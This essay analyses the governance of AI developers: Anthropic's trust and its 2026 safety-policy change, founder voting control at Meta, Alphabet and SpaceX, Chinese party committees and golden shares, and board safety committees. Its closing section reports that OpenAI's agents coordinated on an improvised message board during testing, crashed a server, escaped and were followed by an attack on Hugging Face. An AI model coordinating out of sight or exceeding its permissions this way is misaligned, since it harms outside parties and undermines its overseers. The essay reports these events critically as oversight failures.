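In a crisis, such a vote might favor the founders. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board within three days, when few outsiders knew what he had supposedly done. Anthropic's founders manage the people who would vote, and influence their pay and promotion. The trustees are part-time outsiders whom most employees have probably never met. Employees' consent would be a better safeguard with a secret ballot, which would give them less reason to fear retaliation, and a waiting period, which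 would give them time to hear from the trustees.

### The February 2026 change to the safety policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities improved faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says people compared this commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic in this way.

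On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version built around published safety plans and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. The argument against it is that a company in a close race rarely has a significant lead, so the condition for pausing may never be met.

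Since its first version, the policy had required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes. Consultation lets trustees object but not block a decision. They also lacked the votes to block one in February, because Narasimhan did not join until April and the Trust had chosen at most three of the six sitting directors. The new policy's adoption doesn't show whether the trustees agreed with it or objected and lost.

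After April the Trust had a fourth director and, for a few weeks, could have had the board reconsider the company's position. By October that position was much the same. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The Trust's directors evidently either agreed with this position or had not persuaded enough of their colleagues to change it.

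The episode shows a limit of the arrangement. The Trust chooses directors, who can then rewrite the safety policy. Anthropic's directors have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, without OpenAI's stricter rule for safety and security decisions. A board that judged the pause too expensive would therefore not have broken any rule by dropping it, unless it failed to inform itself or had a conflict of interest.

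### The case for the design, and the case against

Anthropic argues in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record gives this some support, since they left OpenAI together and all seven are still at Anthropic more than five years later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes on the Class F share, so even with his sister's vote he needs two more.

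The Trust also avoids some weaknesses seen at DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind's founders relied on promises from Google, whereas Anthropic's trustees hold a share with legal rights attached. At the OpenAI Foundation, most directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, and so does the chief executive. None of Anthropic's four trustees is also an Anthropic director. Because the founders can outvote public shareholders, an investor who disliked a delayed release could not buy enough shares to change the board.

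The founders' voting share does less to protect the mission from the founders themselves. All seven work for Anthropic. Besides the chief executive and the president, they include the heads of computing, science, architecture and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). The five who are not Amodeis presumably work under one or both of the siblings. They may argue freely with Dario Amodei about research but still hesitate to vote against him in public. Friends who have worked together for a decade can also make the same mistake, especially when each has almost $20 billion in the company.

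The choice of trustees raises a different problem. When Anthropic filed, one of the five seats was empty, and Lichtenberg lists the other four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

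These trustees are experienced and independent-minded, and Bernanke in particular would be hard to intimidate. But none made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher in the field, was among the first trustees in 2023 but left the following year. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

His distinction matters because the trustees, according to the filing, have no authority over daily management or strategy and so act mainly by advising and choosing directors. To replace a director over a dangerous model, they would first have to recognise the danger, probably from information supplied by the people who wanted to release the model. Trustees without technical knowledge could hire their own experts, or fill the empty seat with someone who can judge the evidence directly.

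## Founder voting control at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Anthropic's founders hold their majority through a single special share. The founders of Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet use an older device, supervoting shares, which give them a larger portion of the votes than of the company's ownership. Many younger companies have copied them. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

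All three companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by founders, and sell the public shares with one vote or none. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 13 of them, each with ten votes. The founder casts 130 votes and everyone else casts 87, so the founder has 130 of 217 votes, or 60%. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of the shares has a majority if

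10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/11.

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with any holding above one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. With *k* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1).

This majority can shrink when the founder sells supervoting shares, which usually convert to ordinary shares on sale, or when the company issues new ordinary shares to pay staff or buy other businesses. The founder in the example would lose the majority once the number of ordinary shares rose from 87 to 130. A company can avoid this by issuing shares with no votes instead, as Alphabet does with its Class C stock.

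### Meta

Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B shares make up 13.5% of the stock but 61% of the votes because they carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all of the Class B shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on an investor network's website. He can elect all twelve directors without anyone else's support.

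For about a decade, investors have asked Meta to end this arrangement. The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, sponsored the 2026 proposal, according to the data service Boardroom Alpha. The proposal's wording, given in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Meta's board opposed it. Because the proposal was a request, the board could have ignored it even if it had passed.

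Meta does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how other investors voted. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the totals for the meeting in May. If every Class B share at the meeting followed the board's advice, the remaining votes divided roughly as follows:

| Proposal | In favour, all votes | In favour, without Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
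| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |

The estimate depends on how Zuckerberg voted, but he had little reason to support a proposal to dilute his own power. A proposal to publish voting results by share class also failed, even though it would have left everyone's voting rights unchanged, as Illinois's state treasurer pointed out in a letter published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors.

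Outside shareholders clearly want equal votes but seem much less interested in supervising Meta's AI. Both AI proposals would probably have failed under one share, one vote. On the same assumption, about 79% of the votes outside Class B went to re-electing Zuckerberg as a director. If he lost his majority, power would pass mostly to investors who support him and want better terms for shareholders, so there is little reason to expect Meta to handle AI more cautiously.

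### Alphabet

Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer run Alphabet, but together they have enough votes to decide who is elected to its board. In its proxy statement to shareholders, Alphabet (2026) listed both founders as board candidates, along with Sundar Pichai, the hired manager who is its chief executive.

Alphabet's founders control 52% of the votes and own less than 11% of the stock, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The Class B shares together, including those held by other insiders, carry 58.83% of the votes, according to an Alphabet prospectus supplement. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to be elected, so low turnout helps the founders, as it does at Anthropic. All ten shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting failed.

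Pichai makes the daily decisions about Google's AI, including the change of leadership at Google DeepMind in August. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has much of the real authority while the founders keep the formal authority, and he has to consider what they would accept even when they say nothing. This gives Alphabet a check that Meta lacks, because the founders hold the votes while someone else runs the company. How well the check works depends on whether Page and Brin pay attention. Brin returned to working on Google's AI models in 2023, so at least he can judge some of what Pichai reports.

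Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, with about half of that majority each. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide a vote, whereas Mark Zuckerberg does not need any other shareholder's support at Meta.

### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The company had dropped that status by May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI did not announce the change, which CNBC found in state records and reported in August 2025.

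xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX treats both as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk was on both sides. SpaceX itself is an ordinary Texas corporation. Its prospectus still describes a mission for Grok, "to advance humanity's understanding of the universe", but shareholders have no benefit-corporation statute under which to enforce it.

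SpaceX went public on 12 June at $135 a share, as its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) had announced. Before the offering, Musk had 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX reported that the underwriters then bought all the extra shares available to them. That left Musk with about 82.3% of the votes and 46% of the shares.

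Besides that majority, Musk's control rests on the charter described in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from June. The ten-vote Class B shares alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of nine or six on a board of ten. Musk owns about 92% of Class B and can replace those directors by written consent, without calling a meeting. Removing him as director, chairman or chief executive also requires a majority of Class B, so he would have to vote against himself, as a letter from fund overseers quoted by Fortune (2026) put it. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School told the Miami Herald (*SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*) that the clause was "not common", because boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

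Musk would keep this protection even if he sold most of his shares. If he sold all his Class A shares and 90% of his Class B shares, the Class B shares he sold would become Class A. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he would still own more than half of the remaining Class B. He would then have about 4% of the company and less than a quarter of the general vote, but could still choose most of the board. He can also pass Class B shares to relatives and certain trusts without losing the extra votes. The prospectus summary gives no date on which the extra votes expire.

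Texas law and SpaceX's bylaws also make it harder for other shareholders to object. To put a policy proposal to a vote, an investor must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes combined, so none of them can reach 67% without soliciting Musk.

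Shareholders who think managers have harmed the company can normally bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum holding, but SpaceX requires them to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but only the largest funds could realistically reach 3%.

A shareholder who qualifies would still have to show that a director or officer breached a duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Texas applies that standard to conflicts of interest too. Shareholders cannot have a jury or bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees. Under the June prospectus, their disputes go to the Texas Business Court, or to private arbitration in Houston if a court refuses to send a case there. (Arbitration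 is therefore a fallback, not mandatory for all shareholder claims as Fortune described it.) Claims under the main federal law on securities fraud would probably end up in arbitration, because only federal courts can hear them. SpaceX warns that a court might find some of these terms unenforceable.

*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that investors who might accept all this because Musk has built valuable companies before should still worry about how he will divide the value between himself and the public. This seems right, particularly since he also runs Tesla, which also develops AI. SpaceX's charter frees its directors from having to offer the company certain business opportunities, so Musk may be able to take an AI project to another of his companies even if SpaceX would have wanted it.

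### What can still constrain a controlling founder

The best-known recent test of the rules on self-dealing involved the stock options, worth up to about $56 billion, that Tesla granted Musk in 2018. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued in Delaware. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled the grant, finding that Musk had controlled the deal with about 22% of the votes and that the directors who negotiated it were too close to him. Shareholders voted for it again that June, but the judge did not change her ruling.

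In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options because cancelling them would have left him unpaid for six years of work. It awarded one dollar in damages and did not decide whether he had controlled the deal. With only a tiny stake, Tornetta had put a very powerful chief executive's pay at risk for years, but he recovered almost nothing for the company. He could not have brought the case alone under SpaceX's 3% rule.

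Courts have been a more effective check on founders when shareholders sued before a deal took effect. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Investors sued, and the case revealed that Marc Andreessen, who is still on Meta's board, had been texting Zuckerberg advice while serving on the committee that was supposed to negotiate with him on their behalf. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify.

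Delaware weakened this check in March 2025. Until then, a controlling shareholder who wanted a court to defer to a deal generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the disinterested shareholders. Under the new law, either one is enough unless the deal takes the company private. The law also introduced the one-third threshold for controlling shareholders, so Musk's 22% at Tesla would no longer count as control, and it narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

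Delaware's legislators feared losing companies to other states. SpaceX had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas two weeks after the first Tesla ruling, and Tesla followed in June 2024. Nevada also attracts founders because its law generally holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of the law. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court made leaving easier by ruling that TripAdvisor's move to Nevada deserved the same deference as an ordinary board decision, even though the company had a controlling shareholder. Meta is still a Delaware company, but if its board proposed a move, Zuckerberg could approve it with his own votes.

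The documents that prevent SpaceX shareholders from voting out a bad board also restrict the lawsuits they might have used instead. There are good reasons to limit shareholder suits, since lawyers sometimes bring weak cases to collect a fee, and directors who fear being sued over every decision may become too cautious. But these reasons are stronger at a company whose shareholders can vote out a bad board.

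Federal securities law is harder to escape because it applies wherever a company is registered. In 2018 the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors with a post about taking Tesla private. To settle, he gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years and paid $20 million. SpaceX's bylaws cannot force the SEC into arbitration, because it is not a shareholder, and a federal court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from running any listed company. Listed companies must also make disclosures, so SpaceX could hardly change its charter as quietly as xAI gave up its public benefit status. However, securities law mainly requires honesty towards investors, so a founder who accurately discloses that he intends to release a risky model has probably complied with it.

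Lenders can put pressure on a founder through the company's need for money or through his personal debts. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, and a company losing money at this rate eventually needs banks or investors to agree to its plans. SpaceX's share offering raised at least $75 billion, which delays that need. A founder may also borrow personally against supervoting shares, which would normally become one-vote shares if he failed to repay and the lender sold them. But loan contracts often let banks demand repayment if control of the company changes, which gives the banks and the company's other managers a reason to keep the founder in place.

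### Private laboratories

A private AI lab can give its founder similar power while disclosing much less about it. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, after leaving OpenAI. The Information reported that year that her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, so on a board of five she would have five votes against four. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and its members have authorised Murati to cast them. If all other shares carry one vote each, just over 1% of a company's shares would be enough for a majority.

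These rights would protect Murati from the kind of board revolt she saw at OpenAI, but they would not prevent her colleagues from leaving. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started with two others in 2024, has published little about who controls its board. In 2025 Sutskever reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Meta then hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Sutskever replaced him.

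## Party committees and state shares in Chinese AI companies

A Chinese founder can hold as large a majority of the votes as Mark Zuckerberg does and still have to satisfy the Chinese Communist Party. The party has two ways into a private company. One is the party committee, an organisation of employees who are party members. The other is a state shareholding of about 1% with special rights, which Chinese officials call a special management share and most other people call a golden share. (Elsewhere, trusts sometimes hold golden shares to protect a company's purpose.)

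### What a party committee does

China's Company Law provides for a party organisation in every company, whoever owns it, and requires the company to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, including funding. The party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three full members work, a threshold any sizeable AI developer easily passes. The share of private companies with a party organisation rose from about 6% in 2003 to 73% in 2017.

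In a state-owned company, the board must consult the party committee before deciding major questions, and the chairman is normally also the party secretary. Neither rule applies to private companies, where employees who belong to the party elect the secretary. Committees there have mostly recruited members and run courses and social events, according to The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?*, although under newer guidelines, private companies are supposed to accept the party's authority over personnel decisions.

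The committee's influence depends largely on what other jobs its members have. At NetEase, an internet company with about 30,000 employees, the party secretary is also a vice-president, and the committee usually includes the head of personnel and the editor-in-chief. Neither the chief executive nor any director sits on it. During two recent party congresses, a team guided by the committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions. A NetEase manager said in 2023 that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. That may be true, but the company also has an interest in reassuring its American shareholders.

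Similarly, the corporate data company Sayari (2026) identifies Zhang Fuping as both party secretary and editor-in-chief of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers.

### Evidence from company charters

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) provides the best evidence on how far private companies have given the party formal power. Lin and Milhaupt searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter changes between 2015 and 2018. The party had told state-owned companies, but not private ones, to write its role into their charters, and a state agency had published ten model clauses.

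About 90% of the state-owned companies complied, and so did almost 6% of the private ones, or roughly 140 companies. Private companies with a director or chief executive who had held a fairly senior government or party post were more likely to do it. Most chose clauses that cost them little:

| Clause | Private companies that changed their charters | State-owned companies that did |
|---|---|---|
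| Set up a party committee | 99% | 100% |
| Pay for party activities | 80% | 90% |
| Board consults the committee before major decisions | 37% | 74% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 23% | 66% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 5% | 34% |

About 53 private companies, only around 2% of those in the sample, promised in their charters that the board would consult the committee first. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that private companies mainly wanted to signal loyalty without letting the party into their decisions. This seems right for those years, but a charter records only formal authority. A committee can have a great deal of influence without a clause, and companies can ignore the clauses they adopt.

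In December 2019 the party and the government called on private companies to set up party committees, and by 2022 nearly half of listed private companies mentioned the party in their charters. Around four-fifths of those used a standard sentence that repeats the Company Law, so perhaps one listed private company in eleven had a charter that went beyond that sentence.

### The golden share at ByteDance

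Officials began using golden shares in private media and internet companies around 2015. The following year, China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content.

ByteDance's case is the best documented. On 30 April 2021 its main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1% stake to a company with three state owners. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) lists them as a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the national broadcaster, and the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

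The state investors paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for their stake. This was 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital, which it had just raised from 10 million to 200 million yuan, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. It was a token price for a share in the company that held the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for a leading news app. The stake was worth having because of the rights that came with it.

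The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, and the NZ Herald republished its report. The state owners could name one of three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, an official who had supervised online commentary for the regulator. He could vote on strategy, investment plans, mergers, profit distribution, and who the top three executives were and how much they were paid. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these.

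Wu had more power over content. Nobody, including the founder, could appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, without Wu's approval. Wu could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair, and call a board meeting at any time.

These rights apply only to the subsidiary. In 2022 ByteDance's executives removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name, partly to distance Wu from products such as TikTok, and ByteDance later said that the subsidiary had no part in its global operations. The powers that only Wu holds cover news and video apps. The charter terms made public do not give him a veto over training or releasing an AI model.

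### Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo

Less is known about the state's rights at Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop large AI models. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* used business records to identify two 1% state stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries. A state-owned media group bought one in a film and television unit of Youku, Alibaba's streaming service, and put one of its managers on the unit's board. The internet regulator's fund took the other in a Guangzhou subsidiary, which appointed a director with the same name as an official at the regulator. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control of content on Youku and Alibaba's web browser.

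Tencent hoped that a state body from its home city, Shenzhen, would take its golden share, which suggests that companies care a good deal about which state body they get. Instead, a company owned by the internet regulator's fund paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of a Tencent subsidiary, according to The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit*. The records show the shareholding at Tencent and the shareholdings and directors at Alibaba, but they don't show whether the state has the same vetoes at either company as it has at ByteDance.

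A small state stake in a subsidiary can matter more than its size suggests, because foreign investors often own none of that subsidiary. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so the social media company's public shareholders own a Cayman Islands company that controls its main Chinese businesses only by contract. Four employees hold 99% of one of those businesses on paper, and a state-backed company holds the other 1%.

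### DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund until 2026. In April that year, before taking outside money, he increased his direct stake from 1% to 34%. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter drawing on business records, reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan and that Liang bought all of the increase. A partnership he controls held the remaining 66%.

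Estimates of his total stake before the funding round range from about 84% to nearly 90%. The lower figure probably excludes other people's interests in the partnership. If he directed all the partnership's votes, he had complete control then.

DeepSeek then raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, including 20 billion from Liang. Most outside investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, put their money into another partnership that he manages and agreed to keep it there for five years. A state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The fund had earlier planned to lead the round.

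The Information reported that only the state fund received votes. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Two listed investors later disclosed indirect stakes in DeepSeek, which fits the reported structure, but their filings did not describe any voting rights. One filing implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, according to ARY News' *DeepSeek secures funding for future growth* (2026). At that value, the state fund's money would have bought less than 0.3% of the company.

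The holder of a stake that small cannot outvote Liang and would need a veto to block him, but reports of the deal do not mention one. CIW concludes that companies doing business with DeepSeek are really dealing with Liang and Beijing. The known terms of the deal do not establish that, though it may be a sensible working assumption. They do show that Liang gave up almost nothing to private investors, who might otherwise have had some power to question him.

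The state's share grew in October, when DeepSeek raised about another 100 billion yuan. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts the state-owned portion at 27%, which would be about 27 times what the national fund invested in June. This figure calls for some caution because BGR seems to count the fund's June investment in the October round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also describes powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a listing in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. Its prospectus would have to be much clearer about who holds votes.

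Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, took state money much earlier. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă* reported in March 2025 that a fund backed by the city of Hangzhou had joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan, three months after a state-backed investor from Beijing joined a larger round. These were ordinary investments, not golden shares. A city fund may own far more than 1% of a company and have no veto, though a company that depends on state funds has good reason to listen to them.

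Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's shares carry one vote each, while MiniMax's founders hold supervoting shares. Hong Kong generally limits such shares to ten votes each, the same number as Meta's supervoting shares carry. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, is still private. It reached a valuation of $35 billion in 2026, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*.

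### Jack Ma and Ant Group

Officials can overrule a founder without using a party committee or state shares. In October 2020 Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma controlled just over half the votes in Ant Group, a payments and lending company about to make the largest share offering in history. On 24 October he gave a speech in Shanghai criticising China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to begin. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* treats the blocked listing as part of a wider campaign against technology companies.

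Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators made Ant reorganise its business, and in January 2023 the company announced that his share of the votes would fall to about 6%. State funds owned small stakes in Ant but did not need to vote against him.

The regulators had some good reasons to act. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk, and the government had just published stricter draft rules for online lending. The exchange also had legal authority to suspend the listing. But no company rule explains why a majority holder would withdraw from public life or give up control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Ma had formal authority over Ant but lost real authority within days of annoying the government. *Party-state capitalism under Xi*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a system in which the state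 tolerates large private companies if they actively align themselves with the party.

AI companies appear to have faced similar pressure. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to travel to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The press reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The reports of travel limits rest mostly on unnamed sources. Officials would not need a seat on a company's board to impose any of these restrictions.

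### Content control, symbolism or a check on founders

Many observers think golden shares are mainly a tool for controlling content. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Global Finance, links them to tighter content regulation at social media companies, though she adds that they have also brought vetoes over important corporate decisions. The stakes are mostly in media subsidiaries, and Wu's strongest rights at ByteDance concerned the censor. Lin and Milhaupt's findings support a similar view of party committees, that they are largely symbolic in private companies.

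This view seems broadly right about the instruments themselves, but it should give a founder little reassurance. Wu also had a vote on ByteDance's executives and mergers, and Ant's case shows how much officials can do without a special share. Content control is also important for a language model, because it covers what the model tells its users.

These arrangements could restrain a reckless founder in ways that Meta's or SpaceX's shareholders cannot. If Chinese officials believed a model was dangerous, they could probably stop its release quickly, whatever the company's charter said. However, they would act on the party's priorities, which include censorship and technological self-sufficiency as well as safety. The state also owns part of DeepSeek and wants it to compete with American companies, so it has reasons to favour speed.

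The officials face few checks. The party and its agencies choose the state's directors and can replace them, while employees and ordinary shareholders have no comparable power. If power were divided, one body could stop another, and outsiders would have some way to challenge both. When the party overrules a Chinese founder, power passes to a larger organisation that is even harder to remove than the founder.

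## Board safety committees and their independence from management

Some American AI developers have a safety committee, a group of directors charged with overseeing the safety and security of the company's models. These directors might be able to stop a model as quickly as Chinese officials probably could, which no one outside an American developer can do. Three or four directors can meet at a day's notice, and unlike an attorney general, they can act before anything goes wrong. To be useful, they have to know what is happening and be free to disagree with the chief executive.

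### Tests of independence

The audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, is a good model for a board safety committee. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. The committee itself hires, pays and supervises the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense, and it must give employees a confidential way to complain about the accounts.

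A safety committee has no such general rights in federal law, so its independence depends mostly on what the company grants it. Six questions help to judge the result:

- Who appoints and removes the members?
- Do executives sit on the committee?
- What information do members get, and do they get it before a decision?
- Do they have their own staff and budget?
- Can they stop a release, and can they also stop a training run or a test?
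- Must they report to anyone outside the company?

Companies usually announce who sits on a safety committee but say much less about how it works. Without their own staff, outside directors have to rely on the executives they are checking. If they see a model only shortly before its release, they can't prevent an accident during testing.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its safety committee in May 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's research on controlling AI far more capable than existing systems, announced that they were leaving. The committee did not meet the most basic requirement for independence from management, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. The other members were three directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff.

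In September 2024, Altman and the employee members left OpenAI's safety committee. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, also served. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release.

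The states' 2025 agreements with OpenAI strengthened these powers. The California Attorney General's memorandum places the committee under the OpenAI Foundation and promises it a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives can't answer an objection just by pointing out that the model passed their tests.

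The memorandum is less clear about training. It covers the company's practices in "model development", so the committee could probably object to a dangerous training run or test, but the memorandum mentions halting only releases.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that Kolter, as the committee's chair, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receives all the safety information that its directors receive. However, this access won't alert him to a problem if executives don't tell the directors about it, much as directors learned of ChatGPT from social media in 2022.

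The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that they appeared to have no staff. The Foundation can demand staff from the company, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. But at the time, nine of that board's ten members were also directors of the company, so they would have been demanding resources from themselves. D'Angelo also runs Quora, one of OpenAI's major customers.

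The committee has little duty to report to outsiders. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. But the directors who must be available to meet the attorney general's office sit on a different committee, which handles mission and strategy. The memorandum does not require the safety committee to tell the state when it halts a model or when executives ignore its advice.

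### OpenAI's safety decisions in 2026

The best evidence that the committee has real power comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Executives may respect the committee, or the delays may have mattered little to them. The public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

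Kolter's examples all concern releases, but the trouble that led to the attack on Hugging Face began in testing. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, and that an OpenAI team noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, shortly before the attack. No release was pending, so the committee had no final review at which to ask questions.

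Public accounts show only OpenAI's staff deciding whether to continue the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. That is an appropriate role, but it comes after the damage, and the members would be reviewing their own work if the committee had missed something.

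In August OpenAI found that its Astra models might have reached the critical level for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. It paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as critical, and two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

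OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached this level, because it did not yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI classified Astra at this level without making that update. The campaign objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them, though it credited the company for slowing its training and promising to revise the policy. If the committee reviewed Astra, the framework gave it no standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

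The campaign's account of the August pause and restart describes decisions by the company and mentions no role for the committee. The release implies only that the committee did not use its power to halt it. Outsiders cannot tell from the release whether the committee reviewed it carefully and reached a favourable result or did not review it.

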